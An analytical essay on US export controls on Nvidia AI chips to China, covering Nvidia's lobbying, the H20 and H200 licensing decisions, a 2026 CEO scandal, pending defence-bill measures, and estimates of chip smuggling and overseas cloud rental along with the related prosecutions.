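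A month later BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia had attacked the rule as soon as it appeared, but so had many others. Microsoft and Oracle objected because they wanted to build data centres abroad, and foreign governments objected to limits on how many chips their countries could buy. BIS cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries. It made the announcement on the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, where American companies were about to sign large chip deals. With so many objectors, it's impossible to say how much Nvidia's opposition mattered. The decision also did little for Nvidia's sales to China, which other rules still restricted.

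The H20 ban lasted about three months. Huang met Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

The meeting suggests that lobbying worked, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave two other reasons. The first was that Washington had made the H20 part of a deal with China over magnets. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets in car motors and weapons. In April it began requiring export licences for several of them, and some carmakers had since stopped production lines for lack of parts. The second was that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology while withholding its best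 chips.

Nobody can separate these three explanations by timing, because the meeting, the magnet talks and Lutnick's remarks all fell within a few weeks. Another relaxation shows that trade bargaining alone can loosen export controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by one already on it, which added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of that month, each side suspended its new rule for a year. No single American company stood to gain from the suspension the way Nvidia gained from the H20 licences.

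### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Nvidia wanted to sell China more advanced chips than the H20. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said after the October summit that he and Xi had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had wanted to discuss Blackwell sales, but senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, talked him out of it.

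In early December Huang went to Washington and met Trump and Republican senators. He told reporters that the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, would do more harm than the AI Diffusion Rule. The text of the defence bill was released a few days later without the act. The next day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States.

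The White House also opposed the GAIN AI Act, so Nvidia didn't defeat it alone. Still, the evidence that lobbying mattered is stronger here than for the AI Diffusion Rule. Microsoft and Amazon supported the act and lost, so wealth alone didn't decide the outcome. Nvidia's whole business in China was at stake, whereas the cloud firms would only have got their chips somewhat sooner.

The 25% payment had to be structured carefully because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but under the January 2026 rule they must pass through an American laboratory for testing before they go to China. The government can therefore charge a duty when the chips enter the United States, which is presumably why Trump called the payment a tariff. On $10 billion of sales at a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would keep $5 billion in gross profit instead of $7.5 billion, so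 it would still have a strong incentive to sell. The government would collect $2.5 billion, equal to about three hours of federal spending. That revenue may have made the deal easier to defend, but it's too small to have been the main reason for it.

The new rule loosened the controls surprisingly far. The H200 has about the same processing score as the H800, which BIS had restricted in 2023, but it has full-speed connections and faster memory. The new limit of 21,000 is more than four times the score at which the 2023 rule began to require a licence. Blackwell chips, at about 36,000, still exceed it. American companies had moved on to much better chips by 2026, so supporters could fairly say that the H200 helped China less in its race with the United States than the H800 had. However, American progress doesn't weaken the model that a Chinese laboratory can train on a given number of H200s.

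### What did the lobbying buy?

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. He worked partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, as a longtime board member. Sources told CBS that he spoke to government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

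*NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) found that Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million for 2025, and that another $3.7 million of the CBS figure could not be traced to the filings. Even $4.97 million was nearly eight times what Nvidia had reported for 2024. The controls tightened while Nvidia spent little and loosened once it spent more, but a new president also took office in January 2025, so the timing doesn't show that the spending caused the change.

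Either way, the amounts are tiny for Nvidia, which earns $10.5 million in less than half an hour. If money alone could change a rule worth billions, Nvidia should have spent far more. Nvidia had access in 2025, most of which doesn't appear in lobbying filings. Huang could see the president when he wanted to, and Nvidia had promised to help build up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States. It also helped to pay for Trump's new White House ballroom.

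The most direct evidence is Teter's testimony to House investigators on 2 December. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Teter said under oath that a senior Commerce Department official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. He sent a draft to prospective buyers and included their changes in a proposal to Washington. He also said that Huang had driven the push to sell the H200. So the seller and its customers helped write the conditions that would bind them. This is very close to Stigler's description of industries acquiring regulation, although it shows influence over the terms of the sales and not necessarily over the decision to allow them.

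It isn't unusual for officials to ask a company for this kind of help. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, by providing information and doing some of their work. This makes it harder to treat lobbying and sincere belief as competing explanations. Some officials think that chip sales keep China dependent on American technology. Huang has been the best-known advocate of that idea, and he has an interest in their believing it.

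Nvidia's lobbying seems to have tipped decisions on which the administration was divided. The company failed to prevent the H20 ban in April 2025 and failed to get Blackwell chips approved that autumn. It succeeded with the same president when a trade truce was under way and the chip was at least a generation old, so some officials already had other reasons to agree. Even this limited influence is valuable to a firm with billions at stake, because the lobbying condition requires only a small added chance of success.

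### Permission without sales

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the three months to April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped sales. In the three months to October 2025, with sales allowed again, it sold about $50 million. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over suspicions, which it denied, that the H20 contained a "backdoor" for remote access or control. They then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Lutnick's remark about addiction, which had helped to justify the sales in Washington, may have contributed to this. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had found it insulting.

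Much the same happened with the H200, which Chinese customs officials began turning away in January 2026. Some H200s shipped later, but Nvidia kept telling investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China. Teter said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where those chips had ended up.

The Chinese government didn't want its companies to buy the H200, so allowing the sales would have been a poor concession in the trade talks. This somewhat favours the explanation that Washington loosened the rules because of lobbying. It isn't conclusive, because American officials may have misjudged what Beijing wanted, or Beijing may have wanted the option of buying without using it much.

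Beijing's limits on chip imports are also a problem for Huang's argument, reported in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A government that sees this reasoning can limit imports to protect its own chipmakers, so Chinese chipmakers get a protected market whether or not Washington allows the sales. Huang could answer that three years of American controls had already persuaded Beijing not to rely on Nvidia, and that earlier sales might have worked, though nobody can test that now.

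The relaxations did some damage even though few chips were shipped. Washington had controlled the supply of legal chips by refusing licences. After January 2026 the supply depended largely on Beijing, which could have approved large purchases whenever China's own chip factories fell behind.

### The eleven days without Huang

*NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 under pressure over extramarital affairs, and that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. One of the relationships, with Alice Huang, bears on export policy. She is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips, and American officials suspect her of spying for China. *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports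 that Jensen Huang told Congress he hadn't known she might be a spy and never received an intelligence briefing about her. China denies the espionage allegations, and reporters have not been able to reach her.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wanted to know whether she had influenced Nvidia and, through it, American export controls. No public evidence shows that she did. Nvidia's financial interest is enough to explain why it wanted to sell chips to its second-largest potential market.

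On 16 November, four days after the resignation, the Commerce Department released the rule restricting chip rentals to Chinese companies. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Officials had probably started work on such a technical rule before the resignation, since BIS had asked for public comments on renting as early as October 2023. But the scandal may well have determined when they released it, after they had left the gap open for three years.

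Nvidia also announced during those eleven days that it was "no longer shipping" some chips to China, including the H200, although the government had approved the sales. This ended the legal trade in H200s at once, without a new rule. No company in the oil trade could do anything similar, because if one tanker operator stops carrying Russian crude, Russia can hire another.

Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO, less than a week after its chair had said it would not rehire him, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). Trump had intervened after appeals from investors and Elon Musk. Nvidia said senior government officials had given the board confidence that Huang posed no national security risk. Its shares rose 31.5% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to its market value, but didn't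 recover all their losses since his resignation. In a post quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026), Trump wrote that the country needed Huang's leadership for both the company and the American economy to succeed. He added that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

This is the best evidence so far that a firm's weight in the stock market can win it political protection. Trump intervened in a company's choice of chief executive and gave the economy as a reason. But the intervention protected a person and did not loosen any export rule. Trump also owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to a Reuters review cited by China Money Network. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused him of putting his own finances ahead of national security. The White House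 says that outside institutions manage the portfolio and that Trump and his family can't direct it.

### The three bills in the defence act

The pressure continued after Huang's return. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* that House investigators questioned Huang on 1 December and Teter the next day, and that the Justice Department subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. Lutnick will face questions from senators, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

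On 3 December Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, telling Huang that he didn't care how rich or indispensable anyone thought Huang was. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said the main question was why the government had let Huang raise Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk. Huang answered in his written remarks that the United States needs some limits on chip sales but gains when its companies compete within them.

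Shortly before the hearing, Scott had agreed to let three bills into the annual defence act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the terms.

| Bill | What it would do | Firms most affected |
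|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Nvidia, AMD |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Nvidia, AMD and their foreign customers |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, after giving allies 150 days to align their own rules | ASML, Tokyo Electron |

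None of the bills was law on 4 December. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the annual defence act, but the leaders had not yet released its final text. Both chambers would still have to pass the act, and Trump would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers like to attach other measures to it. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

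Trump has not embraced the bills. On 1 December he played down calls for tighter limits on Blackwell and suggested that he wouldn't mind selling it to China once newer chips had made it "somewhat obsolete". The AI Overwatch Act may not delay Blackwell sales much longer than Trump would have anyway. If its 18-month ban started at the end of 2026, it would expire in mid-2028. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every year or two, so by then Blackwell would probably be at least as far behind its best products as the H200 was when Trump approved it.

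Congress's power to block licences could also be weaker than it looks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure and send it to the president, who would normally veto one that blocked his own administration's licence. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never stopped one that way. The 30-day wait would still slow each large sale and make it public. Lobbying the Commerce Department alone would also be worth somewhat less, because a company would have to consider Congress too.

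Equipment makers have already won a concession. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement to get American permission. The change matters a great deal to Chinese factories because their machines soon stop working properly without maintenance. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Olson would expect concentrated interests to do well on a narrow question like this.

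### Did Nvidia's prominence speed up both changes?

The three bills were well advanced before anyone outside Nvidia was discussing Huang's private life. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the AI Overwatch Act by a large majority in January 2026, about a week after BIS issued the H200 rule. In July Senator Jim Banks got his version into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Two days later Chow reported on the move to include all three measures (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

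Those bills might still have failed in the final negotiations, as the GAIN AI Act did. In late September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to strip or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). About nine weeks later Huang told senators that he supported Banks's bill, and Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the senator's previous one. The scandal probably made it impossible for Nvidia to oppose the bills openly, and it gave Scott a good reason to act before a televised hearing. But lawmakers had also learned from the midterm elections that they could oppose the AI industry and win. The scandal alone also doesn't easily explain the whole reversal, because the MATCH Act advanced alongside the other bills even though ASML and Tokyo Electron had no part in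 the scandal.

Supporting the bills now also costs Nvidia little. It made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, about 2% of its revenue, and had already stopped selling the H200 there. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that lets Nvidia's processors be tracked for American audits. This would partly meet the requirements of the Chip Security Act.

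Prominence seems to have mattered more in loosening the controls. Huang could take one company's request straight to the president, and one department could grant it. Nvidia's lawyer could help draft terms for the whole industry because Nvidia made up most of it. AMD received the same treatment for its comparable chips after a much less visible campaign, which fits Olson's point that the largest member of a group tends to provide what the others also enjoy. A dozen chip designers of equal size would each have had less access and more reason to leave the lobbying to another company.

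Nvidia's fame also made it an easy target. Senators who wanted tighter controls could summon a single executive to a televised hearing. A similar hearing on Russian oil would need hundreds of shipowners, most of them unknown and outside American jurisdiction. Under Wilson's account of client politics, we would expect a company like Nvidia to face this kind of opposition once the public starts to pay attention. But Nvidia's stake in the Chinese market lasts longer than public attention does.

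By early December the reversal had not changed the largest relaxation, under which BIS considers H200 exports case by case. The AI Overwatch Act would add a waiting period for these licences but would not ban them. The H200 trade has stopped because Nvidia chose to stop it, and the company could resume it.

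## How much of the evasion of chip controls is spread over many actors?

Chinese companies have obtained Nvidia's best chips despite export controls, some by buying smuggled servers and others by renting chips in foreign data centres. Hundreds of resellers, brokers, server makers and cloud companies have earned money from this. The Russian oil trade also involves many companies, but the chip trade is more concentrated by volume. Two alleged networks, which prosecutors now say were linked, account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the known smuggling cases, and a few Chinese technology companies seem to do much of the renting.

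### Who gains besides Nvidia?

A smuggled chip usually earns money for several businesses. A server maker builds it into a machine, and a company outside China buys the machine, supposedly for its own data centre. Brokers get the machine to China, where selling such chips is legal, and a reseller there finds the final customer. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the American research group Epoch AI, resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. On a server that the manufacturer sold for $300,000, the middlemen would have $150,000 to $300,000 to share, before costs.

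There are many resellers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Many sold only a few dozen chips a month. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale at the end of 2024, though CNAS warns that sellers' figures are unreliable. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that the buyers include Chinese universities on American blacklists.

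Renting chips pays a different set of companies, mainly cloud providers and the owners of data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, expects the Southeast Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, with Chinese customers holding five-to-seven-year contracts for much of the computing power. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Exporters would now need a licence to supply even a cluster the size of INF Tech's to a Chinese company, because it scores about seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

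These rentals were legal before that rule, but they count as evasion just as a shadow tanker's lawful voyages do. But Tan suggests that officials may have left the gap open on purpose, to watch what Chinese companies were doing and to keep a threat in reserve. If so, renting was closer to an unwritten exemption than to evasion.

### Smuggled and rented chips compared with legal ones

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The table gives estimates from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The estimates cover chips obtained up to roughly the end of 2025.

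| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Company accounts give a fairly good picture of legal purchases and Chinese production. Nobody publishes totals for smuggling or renting, so ChinaTalk estimated them by simulation. It gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, drew from those ranges at random 200,000 times, and calculated the spread of the resulting totals. The results depend heavily on which cases are public. When prosecutors announced one large case in March 2026, ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

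Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first adds up the chips in court documents and news investigations, then scales up the total by assuming that roughly a quarter of smuggling has come to light, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of resellers in China by what each might sell, which gives about 700,000. The similar results are only mildly reassuring, because both methods rely on press reports and share some cases.

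Renting is even harder to estimate. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals. For the upper one, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, then subtracted chips in China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips that American laboratories use. The upper figure therefore includes every chip a Chinese company could conceivably have rented, and King thinks the true number is probably near the low end of the range.

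Chinese companies can probably train large models on chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data abroad, but chips used for training mostly exchange data with others in the same building, so the distance to China matters little. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia.

According to ChinaTalk's central estimates, smuggling and renting supplied about three-quarters of the foreign computing power available to Chinese companies. Most of the rest, which was legal, came from the A800, H800 and H20, chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit the rules. The evaders' share is at least as large as the shadow fleet's share of Russian oil exports, which was about two-thirds in October 2026.

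Still, the chip controls have kept the trade fairly small. ChinaTalk's four routes total 2.8 million H100-equivalents, only about 14% of what the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. King expects the computing power owned in China in 2026 to be less than 5% of the American total. Evaders have a large share of both the chip trade and the Russian oil trade, but the oil trade is still very big, partly because the price cap was meant to keep the oil flowing.

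Legal sales can also displace smuggling. The Financial Times found that resellers smuggled more than $1 billion of chips into China during the H20 ban of April to July 2025. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban, according to Epoch AI. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia legally shipped $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, not far below Epoch AI's quarterly average for smuggled chips in 2025. Relaxing the rules may therefore reduce evasion while increasing the total number of chips that reach China.

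### Two networks behind most of the known smuggling

Epoch AI lists twelve cases in which somebody allegedly diverted chips before they reached China, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The case involving Super Micro, an American server maker, accounts for 141,000, and the one involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, for 111,000. The other ten add up to about 30,000 and include cases involving a college student with six chips and a merchant in Shenzhen with sixty.

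Reselling may be concentrated too. During the H20 ban, one seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled about $400 million of the $1 billion in smuggled chips.

Journalists and prosecutors look for big cases, so these figures exaggerate the concentration. If Epoch AI's total of 660,000 is right and every undetected chip travelled in a small shipment, the Super Micro and Megaspeed networks would have handled 38% of the smuggled computing power instead of 89%, which is still a large share for two networks.

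Megaspeed grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to CNN reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI bases its figure for Megaspeed on the missing 50,000, some of which may never have reached China.

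American officials now allege that the network around Megaspeed diverted about 240,000 chips to China, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026). That is more than Megaspeed's known imports, so the claim presumably covers other companies too. If these chips were as powerful on average as the missing 50,000, they would amount to about 530,000 H100-equivalents, or 80% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. In that case, either smuggling is larger than Epoch AI thought or one network did most of it.

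The Financial Times describes three parts to this network. The first was a supplier, Aivres, which could still deal with Nvidia because Washington had blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but not Aivres, its part-owned Californian unit. The second was Megaspeed, an offshore buyer that could pass Nvidia's customer checks. The third was a route for the hardware and the money. About $3.6 billion of Chinese state money flowed through companies tied to the family or associates of Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until August 2025. If this account is right, a state helped pay for the smuggling, much as the Indian government shelters its refiners.

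This concentration in smuggling fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that a firm with a large gain will lobby instead of evading. But a front company can't lobby. It can't apply for a licence without revealing its customer, and it would lose its premium if the chips became legal. A large stake leads to lobbying only if the firm can approach the government openly.

### What have prosecutors proved?

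Courts have tested very little of this so far. The table shows where the main cases stood on 8 December 2026.

| Case | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | About $2.5 billion alleged | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Servers for Megaspeed and its customers | "Multibillion-dollar", according to prosecutors | One further defendant charged, also a fugitive |
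| Greg Lui, California | More than $300 million alleged | Arrested and charged in October 2026 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Li Ming and others, Singapore | About $140 million of chips, by Epoch AI's count | Charged with fraud in February 2025 |
| Nine people in Taiwan | Illegal exports of high-end servers alleged | Indicted in August 2026 |

Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor whom the authorities call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he admitted four counts in October, including conspiracy to break export controls. His plea establishes that people smuggled servers through a Southeast Asian company, but not that the total was $2.5 billion. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. The plea also does not settle the role of Yih-Shyan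 Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing about the scheme.

The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes a new indictment that links the Super Micro case to Megaspeed. The indictment adds a Chinese citizen, Shuwei Shao, to the case against Liaw and a former Super Micro sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang. Prosecutors say Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Epoch AI had treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate. If they overlap, its total may count some chips twice, and the smuggling is more concentrated than its list suggests.

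Megaspeed is not among the defendants, and no one has reported any charges against Alice Huang. Faisal reports that Singapore's police investigated her over server purchases and found insufficient evidence of an offence. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, notes that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's Jensen Huang broke the law.

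The Lui case rests only on allegations so far. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he used false paperwork and third countries to sell servers to the Chinese government. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that the nine defendants in Taiwan include an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees.

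The Megaspeed investigation was slow, and detecting this large gainer didn't stop it quickly. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Financial Times found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported about $4.6 billion of chips between December 2024 and December 2025, so nearly all of them arrived after officials became suspicious.

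### Tankers are easier to see than servers

A tanker cargo of 700,000 barrels of crude weighs about 95,000 tonnes and is worth $56 million at $80 a barrel. Chips of the same value, at $25,000 each, would fit in 280 servers weighing about 36 tonnes in total, which a single cargo plane could carry. Satellites can follow a tanker for weeks but can't pick out a server.

Chips are easier to trace than oil once somebody looks, though. Nvidia designs most advanced chips, a few factories in Taiwan make them, and each server has a serial number. Crude comes from many sellers, and traders can blend it with other oil or have it refined.

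Customs records can reveal large flows of restricted chips or sanctioned oil. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Iranian oil has produced a similar gap for years, with China reporting more imports of Malaysian crude than Malaysia produces. These gaps suggest how much is being moved but don't identify who is moving it.

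Late detection also has different consequences for oil and chips. Refiners soon use up a cargo of oil, and Russia then has to ship another, which gives enforcers another chance. A smuggled chip needs to cross the border only once and may then work for years. But catching one regular smuggler can expose earlier shipments, which is partly why Epoch AI assumes a detection rate as high as a quarter.

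At that rate, a smuggler who makes a profit of $5 million on $10 million of servers would be deterred only by a penalty worth more than $20 million if caught. If only a tenth of smuggling comes to light, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. Avoiding prison may be worth more than that to someone living in the United States, and Scribner reports that the charges against Shao carry up to 30 years in total. But a fugitive in China may never go to prison. Epoch AI's rate also includes smuggling that only journalists have found, so the chance of being punished is lower than that rate.

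Detecting evasion is the smaller problem with oil sanctions, since most of the tankers on the EU's list keep sailing. Officials have more trouble detecting evasion of chip controls, but an exposed middleman can lose its supplier at once, as Megaspeed did.

BIS has few people for this work. Its staff of fewer than 600 also handles exports of machine tools, software and many other goods. In 2024 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its annual budget was about $191 million in 2024 and 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. The alleged Super Micro scheme was worth more than ten times the 2026 budget. These figures understate the total effort, because the FBI and the Justice Department also work on large cases. But Tan cites findings by Congress's auditors that BIS is already short of resources for checking hardware exports.

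### What would location checks and audits catch?

The Chip Security Act would make exporters use one or the other. One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. Suppose a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a coded request to a chip and receives the correct reply in 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China.

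A slow answer proves much less, because an ordinary network fault can cause it. No answer may mean the chip is in China, in storage or broken. Location checks would therefore be most useful for deciding where to send a small number of inspectors. BIS now has almost no information for choosing sites, so the checks could greatly raise the chance of detection without a larger staff.

Inventory audits work well against large-scale diversion. If 50,000 of a company's 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see ten chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% were missing, ten checks would have less than a 10% chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to reach 95%. Stricter audits might therefore lead smugglers to divert chips in smaller lots, which would make chip smuggling more like the oil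 trade.

The calculation assumes that the inspector sees the real chips. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the group falsified records and showed auditors dummy servers. Combining audits with location checks would help, since those checks send a coded challenge that a dummy server can't answer.

Neither method would recover the chips already in China, and older chips may not support the checks. The bigger gap is renting, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese laboratory uses over the internet is where its owner said it would be, so it would pass every location check and audit. To catch this, officials would need to know who the customer is, and ChinaTalk says that none of the four big American cloud providers would disclose how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies. If smuggling becomes riskier and renting doesn't, more buyers will presumably rent.

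### Does Nvidia have a reason to look away?

Nvidia gets paid when it sells a chip to a server maker or a cloud company, wherever the chip ends up. American officials allege that $7.5 billion of chips were diverted. If those were all extra sales, Nvidia would have made about $5.6 billion in gross profit on them, at a 75% margin. Checking customers more closely costs money and may lose Nvidia some of those sales.

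Nvidia's incentive to overlook diversion is weaker than this suggests. While chips are scarce, diversion adds little to Nvidia's revenue, since other customers would buy the same chips. Diversion also gives Congress a reason to restrict Nvidia's legal sales. The incentive would grow if supply caught up with demand, because sales to doubtful customers would then add to Nvidia's total sales.

Smaller companies have a stronger motive. The alleged Super Micro scheme was worth roughly a tenth of the server maker's revenue in the year to June 2025, whereas a reseller or small cloud company may depend entirely on a few such orders. These smaller companies also do much of the checking, since they deal directly with the customers. Super Micro depended less on the alleged sales, but its shares still fell 20% the day after prosecutors announced the charges (Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*).

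Nvidia told reporters at the time that diversion was "a losing proposition". It says it provides no service or support for smuggled systems. The lack of support lowers their value, although buyers in China have evidently paid well above the normal price for them. An Nvidia spokesman also says that all the company's shipments were legal and authorised by the US government. Jensen Huang said in his statement to senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

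But Huang did admit at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). In May 2025, the month investigators asked for the Megaspeed records, he had said there was no evidence of diversion. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) compares his testimony with such earlier remarks.

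No public evidence shows that Nvidia knew where Megaspeed's chips were going, but the company had some reasons to ask. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Nvidia employees had questioned whether Aivres should qualify as a partner, and that the company decided Aivres met the rules. Nvidia also sometimes visits big customers. Epoch AI quotes a report that one broker's $120 million order triggered an inspection by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. The staff could have checked who was using the equipment during the same visit.

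American export rules treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge, so a seller can't escape liability just by avoiding the facts. But wilful blindness is difficult to prove without a written warning. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company about Megaspeed. On 17 November, Nvidia's board set up a standing committee to oversee export compliance. By then, the board risked more by overlooking a doubtful customer than by losing one, at least while Congress was watching.

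## What happened to other controls that fell on a few large firms?

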